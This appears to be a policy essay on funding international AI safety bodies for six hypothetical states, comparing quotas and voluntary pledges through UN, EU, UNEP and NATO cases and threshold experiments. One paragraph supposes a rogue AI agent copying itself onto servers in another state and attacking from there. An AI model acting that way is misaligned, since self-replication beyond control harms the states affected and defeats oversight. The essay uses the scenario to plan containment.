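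Five shallow tests may all miss a weakness that one deep evaluation would find, so every state has a reason to wait for the most capable institute to do the work. Theory suggests that free-riding should be worst in tasks of this kind and mildest in weakest-link tasks, and laboratory experiments have found the same pattern. The six should therefore pool their money behind one institute for each model, and pay a second team only for the repeat tests already in the budget.

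Containment can fail even when no state is free-riding. Suppose a rogue agent copies itself onto servers in F, where nobody is on duty to shut them down, and attacks the other five states from there. F can't free-ride on A's response team, because the team has no authority over F's servers, but F may be too poor to build its own. If bringing F up to standard would cost $2 million a year, and the improvement were worth $10 million to the six, F would get only $0.2 million of that and A would get $5 million. A should pay the whole sum out of self-interest, though a finance minister may find that reasoning odd. In practice, containment is only partly a weakest-link problem, since A can also block traffic from F, though this would do some harm to both.

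The duty team, which needs 21 people and $9.5 million a year, is the clearest example of a threshold. With 16 people, it can fill only three of its four seats. Assume that the full team is worth $15 million a year to the group and that a smaller one is worth nothing. A's half of the benefit is $7.5 million, less than the team's cost, so A will not pay for the team alone. If each state pays by GDP, however, B pays $1.9 million for a benefit of $3 million, which it loses if its refusal prevents the team from forming. B therefore has a reason to pay if it expects the others to pay, but should refuse if it expects them to refuse.

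Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each player does better by cooperating if enough others cooperate. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes the same possibility for large emitters such as China and the United States. If warming past a known temperature would cause disaster, and staying below it requires their help, each should cut emissions once it is confident that enough others will.

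### Experiments with a minimum target

Researchers have tested this reasoning with games played for real money. The best-known design comes from *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008). Six players start with €40 each, and in each of ten rounds every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, the players lose their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version.

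A player who pays the fair share of €20 goes home with €20 if the group succeeds. At the 90% risk, a player in a group where nobody pays goes home with only €4 on average. Paying is clearly better, yet *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the game, reports that only about half the groups reached the target. Most groups failed across the three versions combined.

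Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let the players communicate. They put 400 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1.00, and every chip in the common pot paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pot held fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. The players first announced a non-binding group target and a non-binding personal pledge, then contributed once. In some versions, a computerised wheel set the size of the loss or the number of chips needed only after the players had contributed.

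| What the players did not know | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips in the pot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (150 chips needed, €15 loss) | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Number of chips needed (100 to 200) | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 |

The gap follows from the payoffs. With a known threshold, a fair share of 15 chips costs €6, and a player who holds back can cause everyone, including themselves, to lose €15. With an unknown threshold, no particular chip is decisive. Between 100 and 200 chips, each additional one lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the €0.05 payment included, a €1.00 chip returns €0.20 to its buyer and €2.00 to the group of ten. B waited for the same reason, since most of the benefit of its dollar went to others.

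Whether players kept their pledges depended on their incentives. When they knew the threshold, 98% gave at least what they had promised, and the two failures in that version each happened because one person gave far less than pledged. When they did not know the threshold, they promised nearly 16 chips each on average and gave fewer than eight.

A repeated game produced a milder result. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) ran a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six, each person starting with $40. Of the groups that knew they needed $120, 90% raised it. When the target could be anything from $0 to $240, only 30% raised $120, but average contributions were $101 per group, 15% less than the $119 given by groups that knew the target. Other groups learned halfway through that the target lay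 between $108 and $132, and 70% of them raised $120. With ten groups per version, the improvement from 30% to 70% was not statistically significant.

### Whether AI incident preparedness has the same structure

Isaak Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, applies this work to AI in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026). Mengesha argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would act together if prevention failed. Mengesha expects free-riding because preparedness benefits almost everyone, while the costs fall on whoever has to slow development, restrict a model's use or keep staff on standby. The argument is conceptual and rests on research from other fields.

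Mengesha's argument is convincing for standby staff. The duty team has exactly the structure it describes, and no signatory of the Paris Declaration has promised to pay for one. The other two costs fall mainly on companies, so a fund shared by states would not remove them. Preparedness is also less of a pure public good than Mengesha suggests, because a national response team protects its own country's hospitals first. States will probably underfund the joint team more than their national ones.

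Cooperation in threshold experiments can collapse when players are uncertain about the location of the threshold, but uncertainty about the consequences of crossing it doesn't necessarily have this effect. In Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 results, all ten groups succeeded without knowing how large the loss would be. Mengesha cites their 2014 study to claim that either kind of uncertainty makes cooperation collapse, but that study varied only the location, according to Hurlstone and colleagues. In it, 80% of groups succeeded with a known threshold, 40% when it lay between 145 and 155 chips, and none when the range was 20 chips or wider.

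This matters for AI because governments are uncertain about both. They disagree about how bad an AI disaster could be, but this evidence suggests they could still cooperate. They also don't know how capable a model must become, or how weak the defences must be, before an incident gets out of control. If the six ask each other for enough money to "prevent a catastrophe", no state can tell whether its contribution makes the difference. They would do better to ask for the $9.5 million that keeps four seats staffed, because anyone can check that figure against a staff rota and a shortfall has a visible result.

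Mengesha proposes a registry in which companies and governments would file plans saying what they would do in a given emergency and what resources they would commit, and suggests that this transparency may substantially improve coordination without legal commitments. It could plausibly resolve practical confusion, such as two agencies each expecting the other to call the developer, but it is doubtful that transparency would make participants honor funding pledges. Barrett and Dannenberg's players could all see one another's pledges, and most still broke them when the threshold was uncertain. Mengesha adds that participants could post bonds and forfeit them if they failed to act, which would directly reduce the incentive to free-ride.

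### From students to states

The success rates should not be applied to governments. A student risks a few euros for an hour, anonymously or under an assumed name, while six governments would deal with each other for years and on many other subjects. That probably makes states more reliable than the players in a one-round game. But a finance minister spends other people's money and answers to voters. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) studied a version in which players elected representatives to decide for them and could vote them out after each game. Voters preferred hard bargainers.

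Mengesha would start with small or bilateral arrangements instead of waiting for a global one. *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* reports laboratory support for that idea, again from student volunteers. For a group of six, this evidence is encouraging but limited.

Inequality is the most serious difference. In the basic games, every player has the same money and the same amount to lose. When researchers vary the starting money, poorer players sometimes give more than their share, as *When Fairness Is Not Enough* found, the opposite of the pattern in NATO in 1964. Hurlstone and colleagues describe another game in which the software made three players pay the maximum for three rounds while three others paid nothing. When the players could then choose freely, those who had paid nothing still gave much less than the others, unless the group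 could exchange pledges. Early habits of payment may therefore matter as much as wealth, and a large state that pays the whole first-year bill to start the work may have to pay it again.

A threshold also does less to deter free-riding when members are unequal. In the invented group, A's share of the duty team is $4.75 million and its benefit is $7.5 million, so A would pay up to $2.75 million more to save the team. F can therefore withhold its $190,000 and expect A to cover it, and B could do the same with $1.9 million. But if D also withheld its $950,000, B and D would leave a gap of $2.85 million, which is more than A would cover, and the team would not form.

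## How binding quotas are set, enforced and blocked

Under binding quotas, B and D could not lawfully withhold their shares of the duty team's cost, and neither could present a small contribution as generous. By ruling out such quotas, the six states give up a lot in principle, but rather less in practice.

### What binding money buys

A laboratory that knows its income three years ahead can give scientists permanent contracts, lease a secure site and start building tests that will take 18 months to finish. Voluntary contributions make this harder, because a new government in a donor state may have other priorities and cut funding at short notice.

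Binding quotas also give a body some independence. An AI testing institute will sooner or later have to report that a model from a member's most valuable company is dangerous. Curl expects that any decision that seems to shift the balance of power between the United States and China will upset one of them. If the institute depends on voluntary contributions, its director has to consider how the report might affect future funding while writing it.

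Curl cites the World Health Organization (WHO), which gets over 75% of its budget from voluntary contributions, as a warning. Some observers thought it was slow to declare the coronavirus a global emergency because it feared losing China's voluntary contributions. But these were much smaller at the time than China's assessed contributions, which weakens the example. The WHO also needed China's permission to send experts and collect data, and a binding quota would not have changed that.

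Nearly three quarters of all UN funding is voluntary, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026), and governments increasingly earmark it, or restrict it to a purpose they name. Even the UN human rights office, whose job includes criticising governments, gets about 60% of its money this way.

Curl offers five principles for funding an international AI organisation. The most useful one here is that the organisation's core functions should survive the loss of all voluntary contributions. To follow it, the invented group would fund its $55 million core with binding quotas and the other $45 million with voluntary contributions. If the quotas were proportional to GDP, A would pay $27.5 million a year and F $1.1 million. Parliaments would probably find these quotas easier to ratify than quotas covering the full $100 million.

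Another principle is that members who benefit more should pay more. The International Maritime Organization charges states by the tonnage of their merchant fleets, the World Trade Organization charges them by their share of trade, and a nuclear compensation convention bases contributions mainly on reactor capacity. Curl suggests that a joint research body could charge by the number of researchers from each country. At CERN, the European physics laboratory, Italians make up 16.1% of personnel and Germans 9.3%, so Italy would pay more than Germany despite having a smaller economy. States might then discourage their own scientists from applying, and Curl proposes a cap on contributions and hiring on merit to guard against this.

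Curl also wants an organisation to be lenient with members who can't pay and strict with those who refuse. CERN temporarily suspended Greece's fees during the country's debt crisis in 2011, which let Greece keep its own research institutes open without being expelled. For members who refuse to pay, Curl lists privileges that an AI organisation could withdraw, including model evaluations, computing power and emergency assistance. Withdrawing emergency assistance would be a mistake, because a rogue agent on F's servers threatens the other five states whether or not F has paid.

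For earmarked gifts, Curl adopts three rules from the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas: require several donors for each project, cap any one donor's share of a programme, and decide in advance which restrictions are acceptable. Finally, the organisation should earn some money itself. Curl estimates that compulsory audits of about 45 AI companies at $200,000 each would bring in roughly $10 million a year (exactly 45 audits would raise $9 million). That would nearly pay for the hypothetical duty team, but only if the member states passed laws requiring the audits.

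### How the UN works out each state's share

The best-known binding scale sets each member's share of the UN's regular budget. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets these percentages for 2025 to 2027. The guiding principle is capacity to pay, and the calculation has four steps.

1. Statisticians start with each state's gross national income, which is what its residents earn at home and abroad. They convert it into dollars, normally at market exchange rates, and average it over three years and again over six. The final scale uses both averages. This smooths out booms and crashes, but a fast-growing state pays for the smaller economy it used to have.
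2. They subtract an allowance for foreign debt from the income of low- and middle-income states. The allowance is 12.5% of the debt, as if the state were repaying it over eight years.
3. They give a discount to states whose income per person is below the world average. The discount is 80% of the gap. A state at half the average has a gap of 50%, so 40% of its income drops out of the calculation. Richer members make up the difference.
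4. They apply the limits. No state pays less than 0.001% of the budget or more than 22%, and none of the least developed countries pays more than 0.01%. The other members cover whatever a ceiling takes off someone's bill.

The United States pays the maximum share of 22%. China pays 20.004%, Japan 6.930% and Germany 5.692%, while 28 states pay the minimum. The 2026 budget is $3.45 billion, so the largest share is about $759 million and the smallest about $34,500, before credits and other adjustments. The limit for the least developed countries holds Bangladesh's share down to 0.010%, while Estonia, with less than a hundredth of Bangladesh's population, pays 0.045%.

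The six states could not copy the UN's 22% ceiling on any one member's share, because B to F would have to pay 78% of the bill with only half of the group's GDP. At the UN, 192 other members can absorb what the United States doesn't pay.

No member has a veto over the scale or the budget. The General Assembly usually decides budget matters by consensus, but when it votes, two thirds of the members present and voting are enough, according to Onmanorama (2026). The threat of a vote gives a reluctant state a reason to settle. Members renegotiate the percentages only once every three years, so they don't argue every year about their relative wealth.

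### What happens when a state does not pay

Article 17 of the UN Charter obliges members to pay their share, but the UN can't force them to. The main penalty, under Article 19, is that a state loses its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two full years. The Assembly can let a state keep its vote if circumstances beyond the state's control prevent it from paying. A partial payment goes towards the oldest debts first, which may be enough to keep the vote (Новости Mail's *Венесуэла лишилась права голоса в Генассамблее ООН*, a Russian report on Venezuela's case).

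The same report names nine states, including Afghanistan, Bolivia, Ecuador, Grenada and Venezuela, that fell under Article 19 according to a February 2025 letter from the secretary-general. On the current scale, the nine together owe less than 0.2% of the regular budget, so taking away their votes does little for the UN's finances.

Massoud (2026) reported in *UN warns of risk of 'imminent financial collapse'* that the UN ended 2025 with a record $1.56 billion in unpaid dues and had collected only 76.7% of what members owed for the year. The United States accounted for about 95% of the debt. Secretary-General António Guterres told members that states had formally announced decisions not to pay, so some of the debt was more than ordinary lateness.

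In May 2026 the UN's top management official warned that cash for the regular budget would run out in mid-August. In September the United States paid $725 million towards that budget and China paid $641.4 million (Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch*, 2026). Together, the two payments equal about 40% of the annual budget. If A paid its half of the invented group's $100 million in September, the other five states' money would run out at the end of June, leaving the group without money for at least two months.

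Article 19 probably helped bring in the American payment. A UN spokesman said the payment removed the risk of the United States losing its vote in 2027, although the country still owed $1.312 billion to the regular budget (RYT9's *สหรัฐยอมจ่าย 725 ล้านดอลล์ให้ UN หวังรักษาสิทธิออกเสียงใน UNGA*, 2026). But the rule is weak, because a large payer can stay more than a year and a half behind on its regular dues and keep its vote.

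A binding quota obliges a state to pay, but its legislature has to approve the money. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026) reports that the UN's peacekeeping scale, which is separate from its regular one, assigns the United States 26.15% of the cost, while Congress capped American payments at 25% in 1994. On the 2025–26 peacekeeping budget of $5.4 billion, that gap adds about $62 million to American peacekeeping arrears. By 30 September 2026, the cap, late payments and other withholding had brought those arrears to $2.95 billion.

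Quotas also do not make an organisation independent of its biggest payer. The United States told the UN in April 2026 that it would not release the billions it owed unless the organisation cut costs and acted to counter China's influence, according to GZERO Media's *The UN's "major donor syndrome"* (2026). A government that withholds money it legally owes can make the same demands as a voluntary donor. But a quota does create a debt that the government is under some pressure to pay, and the United States paid part of what it owed five months later.

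By the end of September, 141 of the 193 members had paid their regular dues for 2026 in full, five more than a year before. Unpaid dues had fallen to $1.46 billion, and one state owed over 90% of that. The quota system therefore works fairly well for almost all members, but fails because one member's share is too large for the others to cover. A six-state group in which A has half the GDP would be even more vulnerable to one member not paying.

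The UN has responded by cutting its budget, which lowers every member's bill, including the bills of members that don't pay. Guterres proposed cutting the 2026 budget by 15%, and the General Assembly adopted one about 7% below the previous year's. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026) reports that the organisation abolished some 2,900 posts on 1 January and that the Assembly cut the peacekeeping budget by 10% in July. For 2027 Guterres has proposed a further 1.2% cut, while warning that efficiency can't make up for members who don't pay (allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says*, 2026).

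One of the UN's rules made the shortage worse. For 75 years, it had to credit unspent money to all members, including those in arrears, at the end of each budget period. If a state withheld $100 million and the UN cancelled $100 million of work for lack of cash, the accounts showed that sum as unspent, and the UN had to give back money it had never received. In June 2026 the Assembly suspended the rule for a four-year trial, so that the UN will return only money it holds. Without the change, the UN would have had to credit members with $420 million from the regular budget in January 2027, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). Any group that refunds surpluses, with or without binding quotas, should copy the new version of the rule.

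### Europe's refugee quotas

The UN's members accepted its quota system when they joined. In 2015 the European Union attempted the harder task of imposing new quotas on members that had voted against them.

More than a million people crossed the Mediterranean to Europe that year, most of them landing in Greece or Italy. Under EU law the country where an asylum seeker first arrived was usually responsible for the claim, so most of the work fell to those two states. In September the EU's interior ministers agreed by consensus to move 40,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states. Eight days later they voted to move another 120,000. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against and Finland abstained, but EU law required only a qualified majority, so the quotas were binding on all four opponents.

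The European Commission, the EU's executive, calculated the quotas from population (40%), GDP (40%), unemployment (10%) and the number of asylum applications a state had already received (10%). A receiving state got €6,000 from the EU budget for each person. The Commission had also proposed letting a state with a good reason skip a year by paying 0.002% of its GDP. The ministers removed that option, so an unwilling government had to either take people or break the law.

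The European Court of Auditors, which examines EU spending, compared the plan with the results in 2019.

| Stage of the EU's 2015 scheme | People |
|---|---|
| Original target | 160,000 |
| Places that member states were legally committed to provide | 98,256 |
| People relocated | 34,705 |

The commitments fell short of the target for two reasons. States had offered only about 32,000 places under the first decision, and the second set aside 54,000 places for people to be moved from Hungary, which refused to be treated as a country in need of help. The EU later let states use those places for Syrian refugees from Turkey.

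The scheme delivered 35% of the legal commitments. Hungary and Poland took nobody, and the Czech Republic took 12 people, but these three countries' quotas came to only about 10,000 places, or a sixth of the shortfall. The ministers had set the quotas from a forecast that turned out to be wrong. Many people who had reached Italy didn't qualify, because the scheme was open only to nationalities whose asylum claims succeeded at least 75% of the time across the EU, and fewer people arrived in Greece after the EU made a deal with Turkey in March 2016. Officials in both countries were also slow to register the people who did qualify.

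Refusals did more harm through their political effects than through the number of places lost. Hungary's government held a referendum against the quotas in 2016 and won 98% of the valid votes, although turnout was too low for the result to count. Opposing the quotas was popular and had almost no downside for the government. Governments that did take people had to explain to their own voters why others could refuse.

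The courts upheld the quotas every time. Hungary and Slovakia asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the decision, but the court dismissed their case in September 2017. It held that the ministers could act by majority, and that a measure doesn't become unlawful because it later works badly. In April 2020 the court ruled that Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had broken EU law. The scheme had ended two and a half years earlier, so the three states had nothing left to comply with. They paid no fine, because EU law would normally have required a second case to impose one for this kind of breach.

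The final ruling came four and a half years after the vote. That delay may be tolerable for a question of principle, but a ruling that late can't help someone who has to pay a response team in the first two weeks of an AI incident.

### A pool that lets states choose how to contribute

The EU needed almost a decade to agree on a replacement. In 2016 the Commission proposed permanent automatic quotas, with a payment of €250,000 for each person a state declined to take, but member states never agreed to this. In 2024 they adopted a version that cut the payment to €20,000 and made it a normal option instead of a penalty. It was again passed by majority, with Hungary and Poland voting against.

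Under the new system, member states create a solidarity pool each year for the states under the greatest pressure. Half of a contributing state's share depends on its population and half on its GDP. It owes that share by law but can choose to take people, pay money or send support such as staff and equipment. If too few states offer to take people, a state under pressure can ask others to accept responsibility for asylum seekers already on their territory whom they could otherwise have sent back to it.

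The regulation sets a yearly minimum of 30,000 relocations and €600 million. For the first pool, which would cover only part of 2026, ministers agreed in December 2025 on 21,000 relocations and €420 million, 70% of each minimum. Cyprus, Greece, Italy and Spain were to benefit. The Commission found that six other countries, including Austria and Poland, had enough migration problems of their own to ask for a full or partial reduction in their contributions. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary said it would neither take people nor pay.

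The rules began to apply in mid-2026, so by late November the pool had been operating for only about five months, which is too short a time to judge whether states deliver what they owe. States agreed on a system that offers a choice of contributions and allows exemptions for states in difficulty, but the figures show a smaller pool and fewer contributors than the regulation had envisaged.

An AI group could use the same idea without making the shares binding. B might pay its share in cash while C lends evaluators and D provides time on a secure computer. The hard part is setting an exchange rate between these contributions. If a month of an expert evaluator's time counted for very little, every state would send cash and the group would have nobody to run the tests. If it counted for too much, C could meet its whole share by sending two people.

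### Why one refusal can be enough

The EU could impose quotas in 2015 because its treaties allowed a majority to decide. Many international bodies need every member to agree, which becomes much harder as the group grows.

Suppose that each state accepts a proposed scale with a probability of 0.95, and that each decides independently. The probability that all of *n* states accept is

P(all accept) = 0.95ⁿ

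This is 0.60 for ten states and 0.25 for the EU's 27 members. The table's last column gives the probability of success if a proposal can pass despite one refusal.

| Number of states | All must accept | One may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| 27 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 57 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

This calculation covers a single decision. If the six hypothetical states had to agree unanimously on a new scale every year, the chance that they would succeed five years in a row would be 0.21. If they needed to agree only once, on a scale lasting five years, the chance would be 0.74.

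Governments watch their allies rather than deciding independently, so their acceptances tend to cluster, which makes full agreement more likely than the formula suggests. But the veto reduces the chance of agreement, because a finance minister who would have accepted the scale in a majority vote may hold out for concessions when everyone needs his signature.

Governments may resist a quota because they fear setting a precedent. In September 2015 the Commission proposed a permanent relocation mechanism alongside the emergency quotas, which gave governments some evidence that the emergency measure would be repeated. An AI scheme could easily raise the same fear. If A agreed to pay more because it hosts the most developers, a later victim might argue that A had accepted liability for whatever those developers' models do. The six could reduce this risk with a clause stating that contributing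 is not an admission of legal responsibility.

Some states use a veto to gain something unrelated to the proposal. At a summit in December 2023, Hungary blocked a €50 billion aid package for Ukraine that needed the approval of all 27 EU members. At the time, Hungary was trying to recover EU funds that the Commission had frozen over concerns about Hungarian courts. The Commission had released about €10 billion the day before the summit, saying that Hungary had carried out the necessary judicial reforms, but many members of the European Parliament suspected the Commission of trading the money for Hungary's cooperation. Hungary approved the aid package seven weeks later.

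The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has suffered more from vetoes than almost any other body. Its 57 participating states, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States, take decisions by consensus. By the simple formula, they would approve a contested budget about once in 20 attempts. They approved the 2021 budget of €138 million in August of that year, then failed to agree on one for any year from 2022 to 2025. Other members have mostly blamed Russia, though the conflict between Armenia and Azerbaijan has also hindered agreement. These disputes had little to do with the OSCE's cost, which is tiny compared with a defence ministry's budget. Because the budget needed approval every year, each state had a regular opportunity to block it over something else.

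The organisation kept operating on monthly allotments based on the last approved budget. Prices in the euro area rose by nearly a fifth between 2021 and 2025, so €138 million in 2025 bought roughly what €116 million had bought in 2021. Vetoes also closed its field operations in Ukraine in 2022. Later that year it opened a new support programme there, funded by voluntary contributions.

A severe AI incident might make governments more willing to accept binding rules. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that binding coordination on many aspects of AI is close to impossible today. They write that the United States sees no reason to constrain its industry by treaty and that China can't accept outside access to confidential model weights. They expect a crisis to shorten the time for decisions and weaken vetoes, and recommend drafting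 agreements in advance that states could adopt quickly afterwards. The Chernobyl disaster and the financial crisis of 2007–08 both led to new international rules, which supports their argument.

Europe's quotas are a warning about this strategy. The crisis of 2015 led the EU to adopt them within weeks over the opposition of four governments, but those governments were not persuaded, and most of the difficulty came afterwards. A draft written in advance would help more if the states likely to object had taken part in writing it.

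### Ways round a veto

Suppose D, which has 10% of the hypothetical group's GDP, objects to the $100 million budget. The other five states can proceed without its agreement in four ways.

The states could let a majority of five out of six decide. This raises the chance of agreement from 0.74 to 0.97 and removes most of D's power to bargain for unrelated gains. But D would then owe $10 million under a decision it had opposed. The European experience suggests that D might not pay and that its government might enjoy refusing. Majority voting is safer for decisions the group can carry out without the outvoted state's help, such as which models to test.

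An opt-out would let D stay in the group without contributing to this budget. Denmark and the United Kingdom had opt-outs from EU asylum policy and took no part in the 2015 quotas. In December 2025, EU leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine but exempted the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia from the cost. In the invented group, the other five would either pay 11% more each, which takes A's bill from $50 million to $55.6 million, or accept a budget of $90 million. If D gives up nothing in return, E may ask for an opt-out next year. The group could discourage this by giving D no say over the work it doesn't pay for.

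The five could also make their own agreement without D, as the OSCE's donors did for Ukraine. EU law has a standing procedure for this, which at least nine member states can use when the whole Union can't agree within a reasonable time. A smaller group is quicker to form, and its members want the work done. The group could tolerate D free-riding on the published tests, but the gap that D's absence would leave in containment is more serious.

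The last option is a rule that the old budget continues until the members agree on a new one. The EU has such a rule for its annual budget and can spend up to a twelfth of the previous year's amount each month. Under this rule, D's objection can't close the laboratory, but it can still stop the group from growing. A state that wants less testing only has to keep objecting while inflation reduces what the budget can buy. At 3% inflation, a frozen $100 million would buy about $89 million worth of work after four years. The money would also stay tied to old priorities in a field where tests go out of date quickly.

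The invented group could combine two of these rules. The $55 million core plan would continue automatically, adjusted each year for inflation, and five of the six states could approve anything above it. D could still decide what it pays, but it could no longer stop the other five from having a duty team. This would protect the plan and its published shares from a veto, but it would not guarantee funding, because contributions would be voluntary and a government could approve the plan and still send less than its share.

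## How non-binding pledges work and how often they are paid

When governments are free to contribute less than their share, contributions vary enormously between schemes. NATO members have no legal duty to meet the alliance's target of spending 2% of GDP on defence, yet NATO estimated in August 2025 that every member with armed forces would meet it that year. In the same year, the UN refugee agency, which relies on voluntary contributions, cut about 5,000 jobs because it received too little money.

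Voluntary budgets can also be large. Ivanova (2011), in *Financing International Environmental Governance*, compared UN bodies' budgets for 2010 and found that the four biggest, each above $3 billion, belonged to bodies with no assessed contributions, including the World Food Programme and UNICEF. Ivanova notes that bodies with practical operations have much larger budgets than those that mainly set norms. An AI incident team would belong to the first group, while an institute that publishes test standards is closer to the second and may find it harder to raise money.

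### The UN Environment Programme's suggested shares

Since 2003, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has asked each state for a specific sum for its core budget, the Environment Fund. When American officials designed the fund in 1972, their advisers suggested a formula based on each country's energy consumption, which might later have become compulsory. Governments preferred a purely voluntary fund. According to Ivanova, the voluntary design also let President Nixon approve $40 million without much scrutiny from Congress.

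By 2000 only 75 states were paying into UNEP. Governments approved an indicative scale of contributions in February 2002, and UNEP sent every UN member a proposed figure and asked whether the country would use it. Of the 135 that replied, 126 pledged or paid something in 2003. UNEP's *Strengthening of the financing of the United Nations Environment Programme* (2004) describes this wider donor base as the scale's most impressive result.

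| Year | Donor states | Income from pledges and payments |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 75 | $41.0 million |
| 2001 | 81 | $44.1 million |
| 2002 | 91 | $48.3 million |
| 2003 (scale begins) | 126 | $52.7 million |
| 2004 | 126 | $58.9 million |

Income rose by 8.6% a year from 2000 to 2002, before the scale existed, and by 7% a year from 2002 to 2005, when it reached $59.2 million. The scale brought in 35 new donors in its first year, but they gave so little that income growth did not visibly accelerate. Based on figures in UNEP's annual report for 2005, the 20 largest donors supplied 95% of the money in 2003, so the other 106 gave an average of about $24,000 each.

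The falling dollar explains part of the growth after 2003. Britain's contribution rose from $6.9 million in 2003 to $8.0 million in 2005, but a constant £4.2 million would have produced roughly the same figures at those years' exchange rates. Income might still have stalled without the scale, since more than 70 governments gave more in 2003 than in 2002. We can't check this because UNEP sent the scale to everyone at once, leaving no comparison group.

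The latest results show the same contrast between the number of donors and the amount of money. UNEP's *Annual Report 2025* lists 106 contributors. A record 77 of them paid their full share or more, while another 87 states paid nothing. The fund received $84.9 million against a budget of $100 million, and 15 states provided about 90% of the money received. American prices rose by about 75% between 2003 and 2025, so the fund could buy less in 2025 than in the scale's first year.

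UNEP calculates the contribution it requests from each state by applying the UN's scale of assessments to the Environment Fund's budget. UNEP's *The Voluntary Indicative Scale of Contributions* explains that this amount is a minimum, and that UNEP may ask for more from a state that has given more in the past. The minimums and actual payments for four large economies are as follows.

| State | Minimum request on a $100 million budget | Paid in 2025 |
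|---|---|---|
| United States | $22.0 million | No contribution listed |
| China | $20.0 million | $1.4 million |
| Japan | $6.9 million | $1.3 million |
| Germany | $5.7 million | $9.9 million |

Together, the first three fell about $46 million short. The fund's overall gap was only $15 million because other states, most of them European, gave far more than the UN scale would require. Norway alone gave $13 million. Its generosity kept the programme running, but it also means the scale doesn't describe how the members actually divide the cost.

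A state on the UN's minimum rate of 0.001% can pay its full share of UNEP's Environment Fund with $1,000. Ivanova found that American officials proposed $1,000 a year in 1972 as a symbolic payment for small countries, and that 35% of donors have given less than that. According to UNEP's *Environment Fund* page, 59 states paid their full share in 2024. That number rose by 18 in 2025 while income fell from about $90 million, so anyone judging the scheme by how many states paid in full would have thought it was improving.

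Asking countries that once gave a lot to keep giving at their old level might discourage others from being unusually generous in the first place. Finland gave $3.6 million in 2005 and $1.8 million in 2025. It was still among the 15 largest donors, but UNEP lists it as giving below its full share, presumably because it used to give more.

Publishing the scale did not end the argument about who should pay. At UNEP's 2004 meeting in Jeju, South Korea, the EU and Switzerland urged governments to use it, while the main group of developing countries replied that rich countries should contribute more (Down To Earth's *No progress*). In September 2025, developing countries were still asking rich ones to take the lead, according to Third World Network. By then, the absence of the United States, the richest non-contributor, had become the more pressing problem. It was the sixth-largest donor in 2024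 but is not listed among the contributors for 2025.

UNEP's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions* (2025), written before the year's accounts closed, estimated that income for 2025 would be $80 million at best. Actual income was nearly $5 million higher. The committee expected a further 10% fall in 2026 because several of the top 15 donors were reconsidering their national budgets.

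### NATO's 2% and what came after it

NATO sets the same defence spending target for all its members. Defence ministers first agreed on 2% of GDP in 2006, with little effect. At a summit in Wales in September 2014, leaders whose countries were below the target promised to "aim to move towards" it within a decade. Only the United States, Britain and Greece met it at the time. Seven members did in 2022, and according to August 2025 estimates, all 31 members with armed forces would do so that year (Iceland has none). Combined spending by European members and Canada rose from about 1.4% of their GDP in 2014 to about 2.3% in the 2025 estimates.

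Russia annexed Crimea six months before the Wales summit, so members made the pledge just as the threat from Russia grew. The dates suggest that the threat raised spending more than the pledge did. The same 2% target had little effect from 2006 to 2014, although the financial crisis also squeezed budgets in those years. Only four more members reached it in the eight years after 2014, while the other 24 did so in the three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Geography also supports this explanation, since Poland was spending about 4.5% of its GDP on defence in 2025 and Lithuania about 4%, while most members far from Russia spent much less.

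The 2% target itself also seems to have influenced spending. More than a dozen NATO members, including Spain, Portugal, Belgium, Italy and Canada, spent between 2% and 2.1% of GDP on defence. If fear of Russia were the only reason, their figures would probably have varied more with their wealth and distance from Russia. Some, including Italy, reached the target partly by counting spending they had previously left out, which also suggests that they cared about the published figure. Members also had to consider Donald Trump, who had repeatedly questioned whether the United States should defend allies that spent too little.

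NATO raised its defence spending target at its summit in The Hague in June 2025. Members are to spend 5% of GDP by 2035, with at least 3.5% for core defence and up to 1.5% for related purposes such as infrastructure and civil preparedness. Each member has to submit an annual plan showing a credible path to the target, and the alliance will hold a review in 2029. Only Poland, Lithuania and Latvia were above 3.5% in the 2025 estimates.

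Spain refused to accept NATO's spending target. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez said Spain could supply all the military capabilities NATO had asked of it by spending 2.1% of GDP, and he obtained a letter from the secretary-general, Mark Rutte, confirming that Spain could choose its own path. Rutte maintained that Spain would need to spend 3.5%, and Trump threatened Spain with tariffs. The exception let NATO adopt the target without a Spanish veto. It also exposed a weakness of spending targets, which measure what a state spends rather than what the others get. A group that set a target for spending on AI testing would soon face the same objection from a member with a small but very good institute.

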